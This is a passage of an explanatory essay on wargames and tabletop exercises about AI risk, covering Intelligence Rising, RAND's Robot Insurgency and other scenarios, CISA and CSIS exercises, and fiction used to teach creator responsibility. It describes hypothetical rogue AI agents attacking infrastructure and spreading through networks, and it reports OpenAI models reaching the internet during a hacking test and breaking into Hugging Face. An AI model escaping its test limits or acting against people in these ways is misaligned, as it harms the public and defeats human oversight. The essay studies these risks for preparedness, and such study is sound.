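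This fits the argument that the hard part is following how each side reacts to the other. A person can imagine how a union feels about an offer, but it is much harder to imagine what the union will say, how the managers will respond, and what both will settle for an hour later, when everyone wants to finish.

In 1999, as the New Zealand government was splitting up its electricity company, a private competitor, Contact Energy, asked its executives to play the managers of the new generating companies. The players behaved so differently from what the executives thought sensible that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the game had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, but it shows the kind of discovery that supporters of games hope for. The executives knew the industry well and had still misjudged what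 the new market would encourage people to do.

The experiments support AI games only indirectly. Most of Green's conflicts involved two parties, a single decision and a list of possible answers. *Intelligence Rising* has more parties, many more decisions and no fixed list of moves. Most importantly, there is no real outcome to compare its 43 sessions with, so researchers can't measure their accuracy and can only look for patterns that recur across groups of players.

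### What the facilitators of 43 games remembered

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024, overseeing almost 200 hours of play together. After each session, the facilitator was supposed to complete a form that recounted the main events and ranked eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers, by how much they featured. The facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

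Gruetzemacher and colleagues turned these records and memories into findings in several steps. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of that person's own forms. The three facilitators then separately listed their answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed their views. Saeri put the answers on virtual sticky notes, which the facilitators sorted into groups and discussed.

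The three facilitators worked separately at first, which kept one person's memory from shaping the others' lists. But they had designed the game together and exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. They also say most patterns happened in "most games" or "quite a few games", without giving counts.

The teams playing developers spent much of their negotiating time persuading governments, sometimes including the rival power's, that AI safety was important, but they assigned most of their own researchers to making AI more powerful. Some tried to get governments to share the cost of safety work. When the most advanced systems came within reach, they hurriedly moved researchers to the safety work that had not been done and urged everyone else to do the same. As the facilitators remark, this is hypocritical, but the situation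 also rewards it, because every team benefits from a safe system.

In the games, American developers often deceived their own government, and much more frequently than Chinese developers deceived theirs. The American developers usually wanted something in return for cooperation, such as lighter regulation. In quite a few games, they agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for resources.

Governments reacted late. They used their moves to deal with the effects of the previous turn's products or to gain a national advantage. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching the most powerful systems. In some games a government acted firmly on safety early, then moved to other goals as if the problem were solved. American teams also faced an election every two turns and sometimes used their moves to try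 to win it. Because the rules favour late government action, it is weaker evidence about incentives than the companies' neglect of safety.

Few games produced a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly. In those that did, the facilitator's secret check usually found at least one team cheating. The cheating team had many AI researchers, and such a team has the most to gain from continuing in secret. Facilitators told signatories how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much effort they had put into inspections. Treaties that teams drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting within minutes. The games produced too few treaties to show how often a well-prepared one would fail.

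In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. It sometimes tried to sabotage or steal the leader's research. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI while the other led in hacking, so a theft on the last turn could wipe out a lead that had taken the whole game to build. Some teams sent troops, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. War never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres, left teams without their researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy quickly.

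The facilitators thought the attackers felt justified because a rival's deployment looked like a threat to their own state's existence. Several races failed in this way even though the leader had taken safety seriously. The facilitators came to think rival states must agree beforehand to leave each other's independence and values intact, whoever finishes first. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement, because they consider that outcome far better than a catastrophe.

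Of all the patterns, these attacks best fit the claim that games reveal what a lone planner would miss. A developer deciding whether to race may think carefully about its own system and who will finish first. It can more easily overlook that nearing success makes it a target, and that spending more on safety will not reassure a government that expects to lose its independence.

### No team waited

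Gruetzemacher and colleagues' most striking result is that, in the last decision of the game, no team chose to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of the games.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the players' choices, because in at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The facilitators concluded that giving developers and governments more information will have little effect unless their incentives change too.

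A run of refusals this long is unlikely to be luck. If 40 teams each independently had a 7% chance of waiting, the chance that none would wait is only about 1 in 20. So if the sessions were independent, the true rate of waiting under these rules would probably be below 7%. But the same three people ran every session, so the sessions were not fully independent and this figure is only a rough guide.

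The rules help explain why waiting was so unattractive. More than one team often completed a system on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system ruined the ending for everyone. Suppose three teams are ready and each system has a 70% chance of being safe. If all three deploy, the chance that everyone survives is 0.7³, or about 34%. If one team holds back, the chance rises to 49%. That team has given up its best chance of winning, and disaster is still slightly more likely than not.

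Some players paused earlier in the game, before anyone reached the most advanced systems. The facilitators observed that this frequently led to better endings because it left time to check that the technology was safe, though they called such caution "perhaps less realistic". An early pause has an advantage over a late one because no rival has a finished system to deploy in the meantime. But players who agree to pause early may also be more cooperative in general, which alone could have improved their endings.

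Together, the two findings suggest that the last moment is a bad time to rely on a developer's restraint. By then, one team would have to make a sacrifice that its rivals could cancel out. Earlier, the same players may be able to stop together and give up much less.

### Other ways to study the same race

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted other teams to design and run their own games about AI so that everyone could compare results. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence has developed one called Tsunami, described in RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025). The game explores how national leaders make decisions while their countries develop artificial general intelligence and absorb it into their societies. RAND defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches humans in most if not all domains. The leaders face economic, military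 and cultural problems at the same time, and the game explores how their choices affect relations between states.

In *Tsunami*, states also have to live with the technology and with each other after it arrives, a period that *Intelligence Rising* mostly leaves out. RAND draws lessons from play about how nations might behave and how to design games on such subjects. Different groups built the two games, so a pattern that appeared in both would be harder to attribute to one set of rules.

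*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the race as a series of mathematical games and works out what each side would most likely do. When Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems, states in the model can end up cooperating to limit who has the technology.

In such a model, the author writes down the incentives and readers can inspect every number, but the model cannot show whether people would weigh those risks as the equations assume. The players of *Intelligence Rising* also faced a shared disaster, and this did not make them cooperate in the last round. Green's experiments give another reason to have people play such a model, because game theory experts predicted real decisions no better than students who had never studied the disputes.

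### Position or personality

An incentive comes with a position, so it should affect anyone who holds that position. A pattern that recurs across many games is therefore better evidence of an incentive than a dramatic event in one game. If a single team deploys a dangerous system, its members may have been rash or bored. But when different people play the same role in many sessions and all make the same choice, their personalities are a less likely explanation.

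Comparing roles within a session helps even more. The facilitators found that teams playing AI companies generally behaved less responsibly than teams playing either government, especially near the end. The players all came from the same groups of students, researchers and professionals. Unless careless players kept choosing to play companies, something about the role led those teams to behave less responsibly.

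Experiments show that a role can change people's judgement even when nothing is at stake. Green cites a 1961 study by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people made different forecasts from identical numbers depending on whether they were titled cost analyst or sales analyst. In another, by Babcock and colleagues in 1995, participants read the same legal dispute after learning which side's lawyer they would play, and each group's view of a fair judgement favoured its own side.

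Green's role-plays also suggest that casting matters less than one might think. For eight of the seventeen groups that played the steel dispute, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the technical roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of these groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups whose roles were assigned at random. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from casting, but students in random roles could evidently reproduce what experienced managers had done, so the description of the situation must have contained much of what drove the decision.

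Players' personalities and backgrounds still affected how they played *Intelligence Rising*. They portrayed a newly elected Republican president in very different ways, with different consequences for existing agreements. People with a technical background concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business concentrated on institutions and markets. In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of AI safety. These differences make it more interesting that players all made the same final decision when they had a system ready to deploy.

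But repetition only cancels out what changes between sessions. The rules and facilitators stayed largely the same, and most groups came from circles already interested in AI risk, so any of these could have produced a pattern. For example, players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned every move jointly, although nobody had told them to and the rules made them separate teams. American companies had the same ways to win but regularly worked against their government. The players' beliefs about China probably explain this difference better than any incentive in the game. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition, a stronger claim than a pattern with several possible causes can support.

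A game of alternative conditions, as Bartels called it, could separate these causes. In half the sessions, for example, a team that delayed an unsafe system could count as a winner if the world survived. If teams began to wait, the original reward for finishing first would probably explain why nobody had waited before. If they still deployed, they might distrust their rivals, or they might simply want to see the dice roll after four hours of play.

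## The case that games prepare people for surprises

Someone who only wants players to be ready for trouble does not need to know why the teams in *Intelligence Rising* deployed. Supporters of this view think a game can be useful even if its events never happen in real life, just as a fire drill is useful in a building that never burns.

### Schelling's argument

Thomas Schelling, the economist whom Jones credited with RAND's free-form game, made the best-known version of this argument in a 1987 essay on war games. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the essay at length. Schelling accepted that games motivate people and that players learn the streets of Berlin faster in a game than from maps. He also accepted that players can try out a policy they would not yet want to propose seriously, and that someone playing a Russian leader or a terrorist can mock their own government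 with little risk. But he did not think these benefits showed that games could produce insights that ordinary analysis couldn't.

He supported this with what he called an impossibility theorem, which says that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An official preparing for an AI incident might list theft, sabotage and accidents, and think the list is complete. She can't check it for gaps, because she would have to think of what she has missed. In a game, a player with different goals may do something that isn't on her list, and she has to respond to it.

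Some of these gaps concern how other people will interpret a move. Schelling discussed the American blockade of Cuba, where even the choice between the words "blockade" and "quarantine" mattered. President Kennedy believed that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, ignored words and had to see him act. A planner working alone cannot find out how an opponent will read a signal. After a game, the other players can explain why they believed a statement or didn't.

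The theorem is about one person, though, and a sceptical colleague might point out a blind spot with much less effort than it takes to run a game. Green's experiments suggest that facing an opponent adds something that discussion does not, but this is only indirect support, because forecasting a decision is a different task from discovering an option nobody had considered.

People at RAND had argued about this long before the essay. Schelling defended crisis games there in 1964, in drafts he exchanged with Robert Levine and William Jones. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007), Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant.

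The wargaming writers Perla and McGrady argue, in the magazine Washingtonian's summary, that a successful game has to seem real and also present an adversary the players would probably never have imagined, an event "at odds with how you see the world". These requirements conflict, because players take a game seriously when it seems realistic but can easily dismiss an event as unrealistic when it clashes with what they believe. The problem is especially bad for designers of AI games, since many of the officials they would like to surprise don't expect the AI systems in those games to exist soon.

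### The "Day After" method

RAND's largest series of AI games uses a method that its researchers developed for nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s, the US Air Force sponsored a study of how America should respond as more countries acquired them. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe four exercises, in which 239 people took part at least once. They came mainly from the Pentagon, Congress, the intelligence agencies and research organisations, and five were journalists. Groups of 6 to 12 advised an imaginary president in three steps:

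1. *The Day Of.* The nuclear situation changes sharply, for instance because a hostile country begins to threaten others with a new weapon. The group writes the president a memo recommending a decision.
2. *The Day After.* Someone has used a nuclear weapon, and the group writes another memo.
3. *The Day Before.* The group goes back months or years and considers which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less harmful.

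By the last step, players have just tried to manage a crisis without the things they needed, so they may be better at naming those things than if they hadn't played.

The researchers considered a questionnaire but thought the answers would depend too much on its wording. They also considered a game with opposing teams but rejected it because each session might develop differently, which would make the groups' policies hard to compare, and because running it would distract them from watching the players.

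Dropping the opposing team made the sessions easier to compare, but it removed an obvious source of the ideas Schelling had in mind. In a Day After exercise, the designers choose the surprise beforehand, so it may surprise the players but not the designers. The designers can still learn something unexpected from what the players ask for. Millot and colleagues claimed no statistical significance for their findings, but believed they had identified the main schools of thought in Washington.

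The AI version runs on a RAND platform called Infinite Potential. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* why RAND chose the method. They think American government policy on artificial general intelligence is more likely to develop in response to crises than mainly through laws passed in advance, so it makes sense to rehearse some of those crises.

A session takes two hours, needs no preparation and has ten to sixteen players. In the games that Smith and colleagues describe, players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. They represent their department's interests without imitating any real office-holder. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like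 the present. A scenario called Robot Insurgency shows how it works:

1. *An expert briefs the players on a crisis that has already begun.* A cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. *The players advise the president.* They discuss who probably did it, what they want to achieve and which of several prepared options to recommend.
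3. *The crisis changes.* A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody knows what they want.
4. *The players advise the president again.* They also reconsider what they recommended a week earlier.
5. *In some sessions, they work backwards.* They discuss what officials could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

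A note-taker records the questions the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the "playbooks" they wanted, or plans for who does what in a particular kind of emergency. The notes include needs that the players only implied. Analysts then compare the notes from several sessions.

The second briefing doesn't depend on what the players recommended after the first. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, a team has to live with the consequences of a bad decision. The exercise is therefore closer to what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game. Players can find out what they would want in a crisis, but not whether their response would have worked.

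### What the players found they lacked

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. In every session, the players' response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI that nobody controlled, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first round could ruin the response in the second.

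Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But when they learned that AI agents were to blame, all four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

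All four groups also recommended responses that relied on coordinating with companies and foreign governments. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks they needed for this. This is a good example of what Schelling meant, because the problem is obvious once someone mentions it. It probably would not have come up if the game had been run only once, which shows the value of repeating a game.

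Players in another scenario, Cyber Surprise, were strikingly willing to escalate, according to the Faster, Please! newsletter's account of six sessions, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI that can find and repair weaknesses in software. As China repairs its networks, America starts to lose its secret access to them. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telephone networks, but the evidence that China is responsible is inconclusive. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. In *Intelligence Rising*, too, the side that was behind often attacked the leader, so two groups of designers have now seen players respond to a rival's lead this way.

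*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a biological crisis in which a virus designed by AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" is based on a scenario in which China uses online propaganda to exploit Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also concluded that the propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because it was convincing. That explanation is plausible, but the designers had written the campaign's success into the story, and members of the targeted public may not have been there to say what had persuaded them.

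The games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic disruption had no attacker. In nearly all of the sessions, players warned that AI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. Income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. Players could not resolve the conflict between adopting AI quickly to keep up with China and slowing down to protect stability at home. RAND recommended emergency spending powers that governments approve in advance and activate once job losses pass a set threshold.

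RAND has also collected findings from games held or set in Europe. Separately, its European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila on exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe these exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI company. Criminals were using the company's model for large-scale cyberattacks. Restricting the model meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset, and the government had to rely on the company's own account of the risk.

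In the second round, a competitor's model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the influence it had over the first company. Officials had also spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as a crisis.

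| Scenario or series | Games | Date | Players | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | From spring 2025 | 11 to 14 per game, officials and analysts | Smith and colleagues |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | RAND analysts, outside experts, some former senior officials | Faster, Please! |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and subject experts | Shenk and colleagues |
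| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers | RAND |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Included former officials, business and civil-society leaders and policy researchers | RAND |
| Games in Europe or with European scenarios | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated in RAND's summary | RAND |
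| German, Dutch and French exercises | 3 | Published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials per game | Shamir and colleagues |

These numbers can't be added up because some reports overlap. RAND has published another synthesis of 26 games across five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Business and Civil Society. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

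Players in very different crises asked for similar things: a quick way to identify who or what was responsible, a way to assess AI systems without relying on the developer, and a plan written in advance. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because players are asked what they lack, and people managing a disaster without a plan will almost certainly ask for one. The lists also omit prices, so they give a government little help in deciding what to buy first.

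Smith and colleagues have proposed running the scenario again but giving players some of what earlier groups asked for, such as the ability to trace the attack quickly. If those players still can't agree on a response, not knowing the attacker wasn't the main problem. Until someone makes that comparison, the players' requests are better evidence of what worries them than of what would help them.

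### Exercises by people who would have to act

A rehearsal helps most if the people who rehearse are the ones who will later respond, and many of RAND's players would not be. In the four Robot Insurgency sessions, analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. Current or former officials filled the other 17, 11 of them in a single session. An analyst who has practised being secretary of state will probably not be making decisions in a real crisis, though the exercises can still give RAND useful ideas to pass on.

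The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect America's networks, brought together more of the right people in June 2024 for what it described as the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an incident that involved an AI system. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, along with Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM (CyberScoop, 2024). Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

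In Axios's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), participants in the simulation said that an attack on an AI system would need a different response from an ordinary hack. CISA later held another exercise and said, in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, that it would use the lessons from both in a playbook for companies and government. It published the playbook in January 2025.

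Other exercises gave a sense of how little was ready. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation in Washington about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events and thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. If he is right, the playbooks that players keep requesting will fail in the cases nobody expected, and practice at improvising may be worth more than a plan. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise that spring with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

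In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, invited members of two House committees to defend the United States in a game about a crisis over Taiwan. They played against an adaptive AI agent that represented Beijing and was trained on Chinese doctrine and past Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

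In the first round, the Americans spread their tokens widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the Americans moved to protect the main transport hubs, it began attacking the commercial software that shippers and the military use to organise deliveries. In the last round, it targeted the data that this software relies on. The exercise included an opponent, which the Day After method leaves out, and the legislators could see the agent exploit their defensive choices. But the designers had chosen all ten targets, so the agent could surprise the players by picking one they had neglected, but not by attacking something the designers had left out.

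Developers run their own exercises, but much less is public about them. In October 2026, an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely kind was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed in the story that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compared the exercises to ordinary business continuity planning.

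According to Axios, though, the planning is mainly about politics. Executives expect a public revolt and new laws after a disaster. They are hurrying to educate members of Congress and want to influence the policies leaders would then turn to. A company can prepare for the hearings after an accident without getting better at preventing one. Axios does not report whether the companies also rehearse shutting down a system or warning the people it could harm.

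### Whether preparation followed

Recommendations that came out of games are much easier to find than institutions that changed because of them. The most famous claim of such influence is about Proud Prophet, a secret American game in 1983 in which a conflict with the Soviet Union escalated to a massive nuclear exchange. The political scientist Paul Bracken later credited it with turning American officials away from the idea of fighting a limited nuclear war. He may be right, but the Reagan administration had other reasons to change its approach then, and the timing alone can't show how much the game contributed.

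A 1998 White House game about bioterrorism has a similar problem. Perla and McGrady recall that it so impressed President Clinton that he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. But Washingtonian adds that *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack, had already persuaded Clinton that one was plausible. The novel, the game or both could have moved him. His request also only began the process of creating a programme, although it went further than a think tank's recommendation would.

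CISA's playbook is a clearer case, because the agency that ran the exercises also wrote the document. Even here, the players helped improve a document the agency had already decided to write, and the exercise did not reveal an unexpected need. CISA official Clayton Romans told reporters at the time that the agency was using the exercise to lay the groundwork for working with companies, and SC Media reported that CISA already expected to publish a playbook by the end of the year. Improving a planned document may be the most realistic way for a game to affect policy, since somebody is already responsible for using the results.

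After its exercise, CSIS recommended several steps to Congress, including extending cybersecurity grants to states and paying for more games with AI opponents. At least one of the bills it supported was already before Congress in June 2026, a month before the game. Playing may have made the legislators more willing to vote for that bill, but the proposal did not come from the game. CSIS also runs such games, so it has an interest in recommending them.

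An older RAND study shows how long a finding can keep reappearing. In 1995, to support a new Pentagon board on information warfare, RAND ran a Day After exercise six times with senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) reported that the United States might not know when a cyberattack was under way or who was behind it. They recommended giving the lead to an office close to the president, assessing the country's weaknesses, and studying how to keep a minimum set of essential information systems running through an attack.

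Thirty years later, the players of Robot Insurgency asked for faster ways to identify an attacker, closer coordination with companies, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Governments may have acted on the earlier advice, since attackers have improved too and the designers told the 2025 players to assume that present weaknesses would remain. But if a game mainly produces a list of gaps, and a game on a similar subject produces much the same list a generation later, finding the gaps was probably not the hardest part. An accurate warning can also go unused, as when Contact Energy ignored its own role-play of New Zealand's electricity market.

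A real incident in July 2026 resembled Robot Insurgency on a much smaller scale. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The officials in RAND's scenario also took about a week to learn that AI agents were behind the attack. They wanted the government to be able to trace such attacks quickly, but in July the company running the agents made the connection. An agency that had taken the European exercises seriously would already have an agreement requiring the developer to notify it.

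## The case that games and stories teach creators responsibility

Some teachers and designers use games and stories to make the people who build technology ask whether they should be running a risk at all. A company can rehearse its response to an accident without asking this. The teachers and designers hope that an engineer who has imagined the people a product may harm, or played the person who released it, will decide differently at work.

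Responsibility covers at least three questions here, and a lesson about one may teach nothing about the others:

- *What does a maker owe to those its creation may harm?* A developer that releases an AI system puts people at risk who never agreed to it. It might owe them careful testing, a warning, compensation or a decision not to release.
- *What does a maker owe to the creation itself?* This matters only if the creation is something one can wrong. Nobody knows whether an AI system could be, but a developer that copies, retrains or deletes one is acting on some view of the matter.
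- *How does blame divide when many people each did a part?* In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands".

The officials Thompson describes all contribute to a policy, so it is hard to say who is responsible for its results. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether they did so knowingly and freely. He opposed blaming only the person at the top, who may have known little, or blaming the whole organisation, because that excuses each member. After an accident with an AI system, it may turn out that an engineer shortened a test, a manager fixed the release date, and a customer ignored the instructions, so that none of them caused the accident alone.

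### *Frankenstein* and the digients

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein builds a living being, is horrified when it opens its eyes, and runs away. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family. People attack it on sight, and it murders Victor's young brother. A court hangs the Frankensteins' servant for the crime. Victor knows she is innocent but never tells the court what he made, because he expects people to think him mad.

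The creature then demands a companion. "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine towards you," it tells Victor. He agrees and starts work, but destroys the unfinished companion because he fears the pair would have children who would threaten humanity. The creature kills Victor's best friend and bride in revenge. On his deathbed, Victor accepts that he owed the creature happiness, but says he owed more to other people because more happiness and misery were at stake. A reader can accept this ranking and still think Victor might never have faced the choice if he had looked after the creature from the first night.

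Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about what people owe to a creation that threatens nobody. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains "digients", software creatures that learn much as children do. Her employer sells them as pets in a virtual world, but closes when sales fall. Most customers lose interest, while Ana and a few others go on raising their digients for years. When the virtual world becomes obsolete, they cannot afford to move the digients to its successor. A company that makes sexual companions offers to pay in return for the right to sell copies of the digients. Ana's friend Derek accepts on behalf of his digient Marco, who says he is willing. Chiang leaves open whether Marco is mature enough to agree.

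Teachers of engineers have used *Frankenstein* to teach creator responsibility. David Guston, Ed Finn and Jason Scott Robert edited a 2017 MIT Press edition annotated for scientists and engineers. In one of its essays, Josephine Johnston distinguishes Victor's duty to protect others from the creature from his duty to make the creature's life worth living. In another, the philosopher Heather Douglas compares Victor with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, said that scientists go ahead with a "technically sweet" idea and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

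Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, summarise complaints that ethics courses for engineers often teach compliance, as if every problem had one correct answer, and rely on rare disasters that seem remote from daily work. *Frankenstein* does little to fix the second problem. Chiang's story helps more, because his characters do most of the damage through ordinary decisions about budgets, licences and which product to discontinue.

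Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, gives another reason for using fiction. When a group of computer scientists proposed that authors describe the possible harms of their work, some scientists complained that this would require speculation. Fiesler wrote in How We Get To Next that the complaint was fair, and that it showed why students should practise speculating. How much blame a maker deserves often depends on what they could have foreseen, so never having tried to foresee harm is a poor excuse for causing it.

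Shelley herself doubted that a cautionary tale is enough. Victor tells his story to Robert Walton, an explorer whose ship is trapped in Arctic ice, as a warning against ambition. Walton still wants to press on, and when the sailors ask to go home, Victor makes a speech urging them to continue. Walton turns back only because the crew, whose lives he is risking, insists. People affected by a new product rarely get to speak for themselves as the crew did.

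### *Judgment Call*

Microsoft's game *Judgment Call* has product teams write on behalf of those people. Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019), in *Judgment Call the Game*, present it as a way to bring out ethical concerns about a technology. A team plays it in four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each, and one of the players acts as facilitator. Take an invented team that is building an AI system to screen people who apply to rent a flat:

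1. *The team lists everyone the product may affect.* Landlords and applicants use it directly. An applicant's children feel its effects indirectly. The team also looks for people the product excludes, such as those without a bank account.
2. *Each player draws cards and writes a fictional review.* According to UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, a page of instructions, the cards give a rating, an affected person and an ethical principle. One engineer might have to write a one-star review about fairness by an applicant whose last landlord lied about her. The engineer imagines what the product does, then what happened to this applicant, and then writes in her voice.
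3. *The team discusses the reviews and picks out the most serious problems.* It looks for complaints that recur or describe a large harm.
4. *The team proposes solutions.* It might change the product, set a policy for landlords or decide that a person must hear every appeal.

The cards make criticism easier. An engineer may not want to tell colleagues that their product treats people unfairly, but an engineer who has drawn a one-star card has to find something wrong with it. But an engineer on the team is still writing the review, and a real applicant might complain about something that nobody on the team has thought of, or that fits none of the principles on Microsoft's cards.

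Seo and colleagues tested a digital version with 45 science and engineering undergraduates in 15 groups of three. Language models played the facilitator and three more participants. One of these participants focused mainly on people at risk of exclusion, another on duties and worst cases, and the third on practicality. The groups acted as engineers designing a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*.

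Before and after the session, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their scores rose, with an effect size of 1.43 for noticing ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Effect size compares the average gain with how much scores varied, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

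These figures are less impressive than they look, because the students rated themselves minutes after an hour spent discussing whom a product might harm, and no comparison group spent that hour reading about the same lens. The interviews are more informative. Students said that listing the affected people and writing the reviews changed their thinking most. One said that engineers like him usually go straight to the problem and its solution. Another, while looking for solutions, began to wonder whether they would satisfy the model that spoke for excluded people. But the models rarely disagreed with anyone, and students complained that this kept the discussion shallow. It also gave them little practice for answering real critics.

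### The Black Mirror Writers Room

Fiesler's own exercise drops the reviews and has students invent an episode of *Black Mirror*, most of whose stories push a current technology one step further and show the damage. Klassen and Fiesler (2022), in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, describe how a class runs it:

1. *The teacher compares episodes with recent controversies.* Students who have never seen the series can then follow.
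2. *Small groups choose a technology or problem.* Examples include online harassment and biased algorithms.
3. *Each group answers questions about the future.* It considers where the technology may go, what harm could follow, and whose story would best warn the people who build it.
4. *The group writes a short blurb for its episode.* It looks like an entry on Netflix.
5. *The class discusses a "Light Mirror".* Students suggest what someone could do now to keep the story from coming true.

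One group, inspired by class readings on AI and hiring, invented an autistic applicant who does not make eye contact. An AI interviewer rejects him, which bars him from every job. Another group imagined a medical app that replaced human diagnosis and then failed to recognise a pandemic. Choosing whose story to tell makes students think about a particular person, as writing the review does in *Judgment Call*. The Light Mirror then makes them look for somebody who could have prevented the harm, which is the necessary first step in a lesson about responsibility.

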